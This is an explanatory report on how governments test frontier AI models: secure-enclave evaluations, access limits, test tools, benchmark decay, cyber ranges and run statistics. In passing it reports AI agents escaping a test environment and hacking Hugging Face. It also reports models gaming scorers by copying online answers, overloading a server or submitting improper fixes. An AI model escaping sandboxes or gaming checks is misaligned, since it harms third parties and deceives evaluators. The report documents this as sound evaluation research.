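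*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a test works with PySyft and describes one conducted with Google, the research institute AVERI, the industry consortium MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. CAISI was not involved, but the method is the clearest available guide to what its partnership could produce.

The test runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything held in memory. Even the company that owns the computer can't read what is inside. It goes as follows:

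1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares her questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running and compares it with the fingerprint of the version they agreed to use. An altered program would have a different one.
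4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. It can black out secret parts of its code, but the enclave then limits those parts to an approved list of operations, none of which can send data out.
6. Both sides inspect what they are allowed to see of the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
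7. The enclave runs the test and sends overall scores to the evaluator. The parties then shut it down.

Both sides still have to trust the chip manufacturer, which holds the keys used to authenticate the chips and writes some software that nobody else can inspect. They also have to trust that the rest of the software has no serious flaw. Trask and colleagues say the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to break the protection. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied heavily on the hardware. A government could reduce that dependence by renting the computer from a company that doesn't develop the model.

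The technique has advanced quickly from a very small start. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic used only public material. The model was GPT-2, released in 2019, and Trask and colleagues report that the test data was five rows from a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot used private questions and a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The setup adds less than 5% computing overhead.

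But Flash Lite is a small, cheap model, and the pilot ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many. A test in which a model attacks a simulated network would also require more machinery inside the enclave than a list of questions does. And because the evaluator sees only overall scores, it can't read individual answers to find where the model went wrong. For now, the method suits secret question sets better than the long agent tests that much of the cyber work depends on.

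It also doesn't prove that the weights in the enclave are the ones the public will get. The developer could supply a fingerprint of the tested weights to compare with the released version, but that comparison would require a separate check on the developer's own servers.

### How access fails

The most common complaint is that testers get too little time. The EU code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, the same four weeks as in the staffing estimate above. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They have to rely on existing tests, and often can't fix and rerun one that breaks. Finding something dangerous in five days is still a definite result, but finding nothing in five days is much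 weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in twenty.

Giving testers more time creates a different problem, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. Testers who start 20 business days early may examine a version that differs a good deal from the final one. The developer might since have added a better filter, or given the model extra training that makes it better at hacking. The best remedy is probably to do most of the testing on the early version and repeat a few important tests on the final one. That only works if the developer sends the final version and says what has changed.

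A developer can also stop cooperating. The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic weren't binding, and no public document describes a penalty for leaving. Anthropic's agreement was still in force in May 2026, despite the company's dispute with the White House that spring, but that shows only that Anthropic wanted to continue.

The hardest gap to close is in access to models that developers are already using internally. "Pre-deployment" normally means before public release, and by then a company's own engineers may have worked with a model for weeks or months. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic offered it to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. The company knew about the model's abilities well before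 the people who would have to defend against them.

Such models can do damage without being released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside test timed to a launch can come too late to prevent such an accident. The June 2026 order has the same limitation, because its period of government access, up to 30 days, ends when the first trusted partners receive the model. Evaluators embedded in a company could see internal use as it happens, but only if the company lets them in.

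### Voluntary or compulsory access

Unless Congress acts, the US government probably has to rely on voluntary access. Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could force developers to submit their models. The most plausible basis is the Defense Production Act, which the 2023 order used to demand reports, but not the models themselves. The Act lets the government give priority to defence contracts, support the production of critical goods and collect information from industry. In their view, a compulsory handover of a model doesn't fit neatly under any of these powers.

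They also think the government may not need to compel developers to give access. They propose that developers give CAISI two or three weeks with any model that has significant new abilities. If the centre found a serious cyber threat, the cyber-defence agency CISA could draw on an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others protect themselves. Developers would have good reason to agree, since none wants to be the company that skipped a federal test shortly before a wave of attacks.

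Developers may also provide better access voluntarily than under a legal demand. They have given CAISI versions of their models without safeguards and details of weaknesses in their filters, while a company under legal orders might provide only what the statute specified. Cooperation also matters when testers have only a week, because a three-day dispute over a login would take up much of that time.

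Appeals to reputation work best on companies that already care about theirs. A developer trying to catch up with its competitors may see a three-week test mainly as a delay. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI signed nearly two years after OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta appears in neither announcement. Under a voluntary system, the model that most needs testing could be one that nobody outside the company has seen.

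American national security law offers a precedent for compulsion. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments explains that its agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The article applies this standard to the safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and finds nothing in it that compels them to change their behaviour. CAISI's agreements would also do badly on enforcement, and outsiders can't verify the terms because they haven't seen them.

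Europe's experience so far suggests that a legal right to access has limited effect on its own. The Commission can demand access and impose very large fines, but CAISI and UK AISI, which can do neither, have tested far more frontier models. Part of the difference is that the EU's powers are only a few months old. The rest is probably due to the other two agencies' experience and working relationships with developers, which can't be created quickly through legislation.

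A law could set a minimum and leave deeper access to agreement. The AL1 package would be a sensible minimum for the most capable models, because it includes a version without refusals and at least 20 business days of testing, and doesn't require the developer to expose its weights. The law would mainly affect developers that would otherwise refuse, since cooperative companies already provide much of the package.

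Even the voluntary system depends partly on the possibility that Congress will pass a mandatory one. Ball and Frazier tell developers that cooperating is the most likely way to keep a mandatory scheme "off the table". If they are right about the companies' motives, access will become less reliable whenever Congress looks unlikely to act.

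## Building test tools and replacing them as models improve

An agency that gets five days with an unreleased model needs tests that are ready before the model arrives and hard enough to show what it can do. Public bodies have built a good deal of testing software since 2023, but most of what they have published doesn't measure the dangerous abilities that most concerned the drafters of the 2023 order. Tests of those abilities also go out of date quickly. By early 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every five months.

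### The parts of a test

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, its program for writing and running evaluations, as free open-source software. The *Inspect* manual uses a "capture the flag" task as an example, a hacking exercise in which the player has to find a secret piece of text, the flag, on a computer. The flag might be in an encrypted file, with the password in another folder on the same machine.

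The task is a record in a data file. It holds the instructions for the model, the files that make up the puzzle and the correct flag, which the model doesn't see.

The environment is a sandbox, an isolated space where the model can run commands without reaching the tester's systems. Inspect copies the puzzle's files into it at the start. If whoever wrote the task forgot to include the file with the password, every model will probably fail.

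A language model only produces text, so an agent scaffold turns that text into actions. Inspect's standard scaffold sends the model the instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model replies with another. The loop continues until the model submits a correct answer or reaches a limit. One example in the manual allows 30 messages and three submissions, and both limits affect the score. With three submissions, a model with an independent 40% chance of being right on each would pass about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup> = 0.784).

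The scorer checks whether the correct flag appears anywhere in the submitted answer. This is fast and needs no human judgement, but a model that pasted in a long file containing the flag would pass without having recognised it.

The log records the messages, commands, outputs and scores. In this example, it would show whether a model failed because it never looked in the other folder or because the password wasn't there. Testers can also run a program over the logs to pick out refusals, broken environments and signs that a model recognised the test.

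Because these parts are separate, a tester can run the same task on models from more than 20 providers, or keep the model and try a different scaffold. Inspect also comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research gave up its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments have adopted it. The playbook itself covers what else a testing team needs, including safe places to run untrusted code, records of every call to a company's model, and enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models.

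A small agency can save months by starting from shared software such as Inspect. But a fault in Inspect could affect the results of several supposedly independent testers.

### What public bodies have built

The table lists the main American tools, each with the closest task in the 2023 order. Trump cancelled the order before the last four came out, so those are matched only by subject, and the match doesn't mean that the order produced them.

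| Tool | Built by | Public since | What it measures or does | Closest task in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | NIST | May 2024 | Risks and effects of AI applications in use | Evaluation guidance and benchmarks |
| Dioptra | NIST | July 2024 | How much an attack damages a model's performance | Testing environments |
| Nuclear classifier | Energy Department and Anthropic | August 2025 | Picks out worrying conversations about nuclear subjects | Energy Department guardrails |
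| Mjölnir AI Testbed | Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore | April 2026 | How well energy companies' models resist attack | Energy Department testbeds |
| AI Technology Evaluation | NIST | July 2026 | Accuracy on private scientific and video data | Testing environments |
| DualChem | Scale AI and CAISI | October 2026 | Answers to chemistry questions with peaceful and harmful uses | Evaluation guidance and benchmarks |

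ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) combines ordinary model tests with red-teaming and trials by members of the public. The pilot used harmless stand-ins for serious problems. In one scenario, a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away their plots, which tests whether an application can avoid revealing protected information. NIST also counts a generative AI challenge, announced a month before ARIA, towards the same group of assignments.

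NIST released Dioptra on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order. It had published an earlier version in 2022. A user loads a model, chooses an attack and measures how far performance falls. For instance, the attack might alter a few pixels in each photograph given to a program that recognises road signs. The 2024 version worked only on models that the user could run locally, so it couldn't test GPT-4o or Claude on their developers' servers.

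Mjölnir does a similar job for the electricity grid. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model and run attacks on it to see how likely it is to behave unsafely or leak private data. A utility choosing between two products can compare how well each withstands the attacks. The department presents the platform as part of the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for using AI in science.

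Anthropic developed the nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. It sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones, so that a student can ask how a reactor works without being flagged. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had been right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. Officials knew which kinds of question were worrying, and Anthropic had the model and the users. The classifier is a safeguard, though, and doesn't measure how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons.

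NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July. Outside organisations each give NIST a dataset nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) presents the exclusive data as the programme's selling point. The first three tasks use images from quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. AITE started with results from one model, but NIST says in its road map that it hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests automatically. Because there are still so few tasks, NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data.

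DualChem is the first benchmark from a February 2025 agreement between CAISI and Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers. Experts chose its 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives the example of synthesising a protein, where the same process could make something useful or dangerous. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time. The best scored roughly 67%.

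Scale also checked whether the models refused more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit. Its researchers expected this pattern but did not find it. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale describes the benchmark as measuring how much help a novice could get. A set of questions can measure only part of that, because a novice might misunderstand a correct answer or lack the skill to use it in a laboratory.

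Of the six tools, only DualChem tests what a frontier model could contribute to a serious crime, and it was released three years after the order. Mjölnir and Dioptra deal with attacks on models, while AITE so far measures how useful models are to researchers and public-safety agencies. CAISI and the Energy Department also have private tests, so the public list understates what the government can do. But outsiders can learn little from the list about how good the government's tests of dangerous abilities are.

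### Choices in making a test

If an agency publishes its test questions, anyone can reproduce the results and look for mistakes. But developers may then train models on the questions, sometimes by accident, because training data include large parts of the internet. A correct answer may show only that the model remembers it.

A held-out test avoids this by keeping the questions private. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. He said Scale had taken care that models had never seen DualChem's questions. But when an agency keeps its questions private, outsiders can't check the test.

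Some tests have to be classified, such as questions on weapon design and the benchmark for the June 2026 order's cyber threshold. That secrecy can easily extend well beyond the test questions. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Agencies could publish their methods and a sample of retired questions at much less risk, which would at least let outside experts judge the quality of the work.

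CAISI builds some tests and gets others from partners. In a March presentation to its advisers, NIST (2026) listed agreements with METR, Scale, the research institute RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities. The agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks and let it share versions it has improved. With perhaps thirty staff, the centre could hardly cover biology, chemistry and hacking without partners.

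Commissioning a test from a contractor takes time, and the contractor learns the questions. DualChem appeared 20 months after CAISI and Scale announced their agreement. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, so a company partly owned by an AI developer helped write a government test that might be used on Meta's models. Nothing suggests that Scale has passed on any questions. CAISI could still reduce the risk of a leak by writing some of the final questions itself and not showing them to the contractor.

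NIST is also encouraging organisations to write their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method, published in August, for designing evaluations to fit an organisation's needs.

The agency also has to decide who or what marks the answers. A program can check a flag or a multiple-choice answer instantly. Long written answers are harder to mark, and using experts quickly becomes expensive. If a chemist spent five minutes on each of 600 answers from each of 30 models, the marking would take 1,500 hours.

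Testers often use another AI model to mark answers. In Inspect, the model under test marks its own written answers unless the tester chooses a different one, which is easy to overlook. A sensible compromise is for experts to mark a few hundred answers and check how often the automatic marker agrees with them. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI's draft guidance recommends automated benchmarks mainly for structured tasks that evaluators can verify and that stay stable. These benchmarks work less well when the answer is a matter of judgement or people take part in the task.

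### How quickly tests go out of date

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an independent research institute. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch declared the set saturated. It had lasted about 14 months, which is less time than DualChem took to produce. MMLU lasted roughly four years.

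The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task.

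In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. NIST's deadline in the 2023 order shows what such growth means for a team building a test:

270 days ≈ 8.9 months

8.9 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 1.9 doublings

2<sup>1.9</sup> ≈ 3.7

By the time the team finishes on day 270, models can complete tasks about 3.7 times as long as they could when it started. This figure depends on the doubling time, estimates of which differ. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that involved ten security professionals and used a 50% success rate. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time for METR's software tasks.

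| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over 270 days |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.2-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.9-fold |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.7-fold |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 4.3-fold |

The team will also want to use the test for a while after finishing it. At the February growth rate, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would become about an hour by day 270 and nearly six hours a year after that. A cautious team that began work in September 2025 might therefore have made its longest tasks eight hours long and thought this left some room to spare.

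By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six of UK AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the same token budget. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them. The institute couldn't say whether the two models marked a one-off jump or a faster trend, partly because its longest task, at 12 hours, was too short to show where they would begin to fail.

Longer tasks are also slower and more expensive to calibrate. UK AISI has timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. Timing three experts on a 12-hour task takes 36 hours of skilled work. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, the cost of timing people on a suitable task doubles at the same rate.

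### Faults in the tests

Tests can also contain errors, which often become obvious only when models can solve nearly everything else. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is a well-documented example. The model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a problem, and writes a fix, which automated tests then check. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers had screened the tasks for quality, and companies widely reported their scores on it when they released models.

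OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were very hard or broken. It reviewed the 138 tasks that models often failed, which were 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

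That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the set. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The leading models were already close to that, so much of the apparent slowdown may have come from the benchmark. OpenAI also found that some of the problems and solutions were in models' training data. A model could then pass a faulty test by reproducing the specific fix the test required from memory, so a score above 84% might reflect memorization more than programming ability.

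OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, using a program that examined models' attempts and failure records, and judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. If that share applies to the public tasks, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the faults may have made tasks too easy.

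OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. Its audits are still useful because the tasks are public and anyone can check them. Mistakes are common in other benchmarks too. When Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, although specialist mathematicians had written them.

Rejecting correct answers is the more dangerous fault in a public agency's test, because it can make a capable model look harmless. An agency that keeps its test private can't rely on outsiders to find such faults. It has to pay a second group of experts to solve every task before it uses the test, and then read the logs of any task that every model fails.

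### Making a test last longer

A test lasts longer if it starts with headroom, meaning many tasks that no current model can do. Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, helps to show why. In its usual form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that the question gives about ability is a<sup>2</sup>P(1 − P). This is highest when the model has a 50% chance of being right, and it is about 13 times lower when the chance is 98%. So if the questions are otherwise equally good, 600 that a model gets right 98% of the time are worth about 47 that it gets right half the time.

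At RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied this method to tests of biology knowledge that could be used to help or harm (*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, 2026). Many tasks no longer gave useful information, but a group of hard ones still distinguished between models. The models had recently improved mostly on difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. An agency may therefore be able to keep an ageing benchmark useful by dropping its easy questions and adding more of the hardest kind.

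The top score on DualChem is roughly 67%, which leaves some room to measure improvement. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced a different chemistry benchmark, MedChemBench, which has much less room. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit at launch and GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3%, a difference of about one problem on the 99-problem test.

UK AISI keeps its narrow cyber tasks hard enough to measure models by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable across models, but the results understate what a model could do for an attacker with a larger token budget. The institute is also building new cyber ranges and adding active defences to make them harder.

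An old test can still be useful for weaker models. The UK AI Security Institute found that an open-weight model it tested was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. A test that has just become too easy for the leading models may therefore still distinguish between open-weight models for a few months.

Rolling replacement keeps a test fresh by changing part of it at regular intervals. An agency could replace a quarter of the questions every six months and keep the rest to link new scores with old ones, much as examination boards do. Dated questions also help, because a tester can score a model only on those published after its training data end. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark introduced by academic researchers in 2024, allows this by collecting problems from new coding contests. The agency has to pay for new questions every year, so it needs to fund the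 test as an ongoing program.

A program can also generate new tasks from a template. For a hacking test, it might build a small network with different passwords, machine names and weak points each time, and record the correct answer for each version. Memorising one version helps very little with the next. In 2024, researchers at Apple varied a school arithmetic benchmark in this way, changing the names and numbers, and found that models tended to do worse on the new versions. But tasks made from the same template are usually about equally hard, so a model that has learned the general method can solve all of them. Any mistake in the template also appears in every task.

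### The face recognition precedent

NIST has kept one testing programme going for decades by using private data. It began testing commercial face recognition software in 2000 and has tested it continuously since 2017. Developers send their programs to NIST, which runs them on its own computers with photographs from sources such as visa applications and police records. The developers never receive the photographs. NIST publishes the error rates, and developers can later submit a better version.

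The tests have stayed useful even as the programs have improved greatly. In 2018, NIST reported that the best program failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. Error rates this small are measurable because the collection is so large. In a million searches, a program with a 0.2% error rate fails about 2,000 times and one with a 0.1% rate about 1,000 times, so the better program is easy to identify. On a 600-question test, each would fail about once.

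Private data also let NIST study new questions without a new test. In 2019, it used photographs it already held to compare programs' error rates across demographic groups, and found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces far more often than white ones.

AITE follows this approach fairly closely, with voluntary entry, private data and a public leaderboard. The approach is harder to apply to dangerous abilities in frontier systems. Developers of face recognition software give NIST a complete program that it can run without an internet connection, while the makers of GPT and Claude keep their models' weights. The government also collects millions of photographs when it issues visas and polices borders. It has no similar supply of unpublished problems in virology or network intrusion, so it has to pay experts to write each one.

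In face recognition, comparing two photographs is also the same task in 2026 as it was in 2000, and NIST knows which photographs show the same person. But better language models can attempt new kinds of task, so testers have to keep deciding what to measure as well as collecting more data.

Companies that sell face recognition want the highest possible score because government buyers read the results, so they submit their best program. A developer whose model is tested for hacking ability may prefer a low score, since a high one could delay the release or bring restrictions. The agency then has to draw out the model's best performance without relying on the developer.

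## Running a capability test

A model's score in a capability test depends on choices testers make before it starts and on how carefully they check what it did. UK AISI has published a lot of detail about The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which it has tested at least 15 models. It is a good example of how to run a test, and it also shows that ten attempts can prove little.

### The question and the model version

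The testers first write down exactly what they want to know. For The Last Ones, the question is roughly whether a model already connected to a small, weakly defended company network can take it over without human help. "Is this model dangerous to companies?" would be too vague, because nobody could say what score would count as a yes.

The network has about 20 machines across four separate sections, called subnets. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts without any passwords. It has to find weak points, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates would take a person 20 hours.

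UK AISI reports how many runs reach the end and the average number of steps completed. The average credits partial progress, but it's hard to interpret. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so going from step 28 to step 32 may be a bigger advance than going from 8 to 12. The steps must also be completed in order, so a model that gets stuck at step 12 can't show that it could have managed step 20.

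Next, the testers specify the exact version of the model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. In May, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in six of ten. Both versions had the same name, so a report that gave only the name would have omitted a possible reason for the difference. Testers should also record which safeguards were on and how much reasoning the model could do before answering.

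### Scaffold, budget and elicitation

The scaffold for The Last Ones was a simple loop like Inspect's standard one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the model worked from Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold condensed earlier parts of the run as it continued.

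This budget was 40 times the limit for UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, and the institute expected it to do better still with a larger budget.

Large token budgets also make tests expensive to repeat. UK AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times each with up to 100 million, so its estimates for those models are less reliable at the higher budget.

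Elicitation also includes finding prompts and tools that suit the model. Testers should do this on practice tasks and then stop changing the set-up, because someone who keeps adjusting it on the real test will eventually find a version that scores well by luck. They also need to put similar effort into every model they compare. UK AISI said its tests might slightly understate what open-weight models can do because nobody had tuned those models for the tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

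A low score can also come from a mistake in running the model. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it first checked that it could reproduce the developer's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This check takes little effort, and any agency that hosts a model itself should probably do it.

### Checking the logs for cheating

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In 2025, CAISI used a language model to search its old logs for such cases, and staff checked each apparent success themselves.

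Some agents had found the answers online. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, and some competitors have published their solutions. GPT-5 solved a puzzle this way three times, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. Giving an agent internet access so that it can download tools may also give it the answers.

Other agents satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task. In one test, GPT-4o had to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular software flaw. The model overloaded the server instead, and the scorer gave it full credit. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 programming tasks with changes that wouldn't have fixed the problem properly.

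Five tasks out of 498 add one percentage point to a score, which rarely matters. But a single answer from the internet adds 2.5 points on Cybench if the model attempts each puzzle once. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI searched the Cybench logs and found that every model had tried to guess at least one answer, but none had guessed correctly. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases.

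Testers can also use logs to find out why a model failed. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, UK AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. The failure therefore showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

### How much ten runs can show

A model can take a different route each time it attempts the same task, so testers repeat the run and estimate how often it would succeed in the long term. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show the uncertainty in that estimate. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the 95% interval is

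(p + z<sup>2</sup>/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z<sup>2</sup>/4n<sup>2</sup>)) ÷ (1 + z<sup>2</sup>/n)

where z is 1.96. For three completions in ten, this gives

(0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384 = 0.11 to 0.60

The first version of Mythos Preview might therefore complete The Last Ones between 11% and 60% of the time. The table gives intervals for the main published results.

| Model | Reported | Completed runs | 95% interval |
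|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Best closed model in earlier tests | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of successes and failures, gives a p-value of 0.37. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons. The runs on The Last Ones alone therefore don't establish that the newer version was better. It probably was, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

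UK AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. With ten runs, each completion changes the score by ten percentage points. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs. UK AISI's later post gives the result as three of ten and doesn't explain the change.

Ten runs can still reveal a large difference. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with American models. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while the best closed model completed it in seven of ten, a difference with a p-value of about 0.02. Four publicly released closed models had completed it by then, and the strongest averaged 28.5 steps.

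### NIST's statistical guidance

More runs on The Last Ones would give a better estimate of the model's performance on that network, but they wouldn't show how well it would do on a different one. This distinction is the main contribution of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. The report separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the report is meant to correct faults including unstated assumptions and poor estimates of uncertainty.

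The difference can be large. Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks five times each. It has a 90% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, so its average score is 50%. The variance of a single attempt is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the variance between tasks is 0.4<sup>2</sup> = 0.16. The 95% margins are then:

- for these 40 tasks: 1.96 × √(0.09/200) ≈ 4 percentage points
- for similar tasks in general: 1.96 × √(0.16/40 + 0.09/200) ≈ 13 percentage points

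A tester who treated all 200 attempts as unrelated would get a margin of 7 points, which is wrong for both questions. Running each task 50 times would reduce the 4-point margin to about 1 point but hardly change the 13-point margin. To reduce the larger margin, the tester needs more tasks.

Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These statistical models resemble the item response formula used to find uninformative questions, but treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, their report applies the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

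The method assumes the questions are a reasonable sample of some wider set of tasks. Benchmark writers often choose tasks because they are easy to mark or already available, and no formula can correct for that. The method also helps little with The Last Ones, because results from one network can't show how much results vary between networks.

AI 800-3 is a finished, non-binding report. NIST's broader guidance on running benchmarks, AI 800-2, came out as a draft, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026.

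### A harder network

UK AISI's next published range result showed the difference between models much more clearly. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest network so far. The institute had spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps and had not deliberately included a route to the target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

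GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 76–100%. For GPT-6 Astra, it is 74–100% without the interrupted run, or 65–99% if that run counts as a failure. The choice makes little difference here, but testers should decide which runs to exclude before they see the results.

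The test differed somewhat from the one UK AISI had planned, because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from their starting machine, although they still had no passwords. The runs therefore tested what a model can do from inside a network, not whether it can get in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automatic protection but no security team, and that a Windows feature for protecting login details was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

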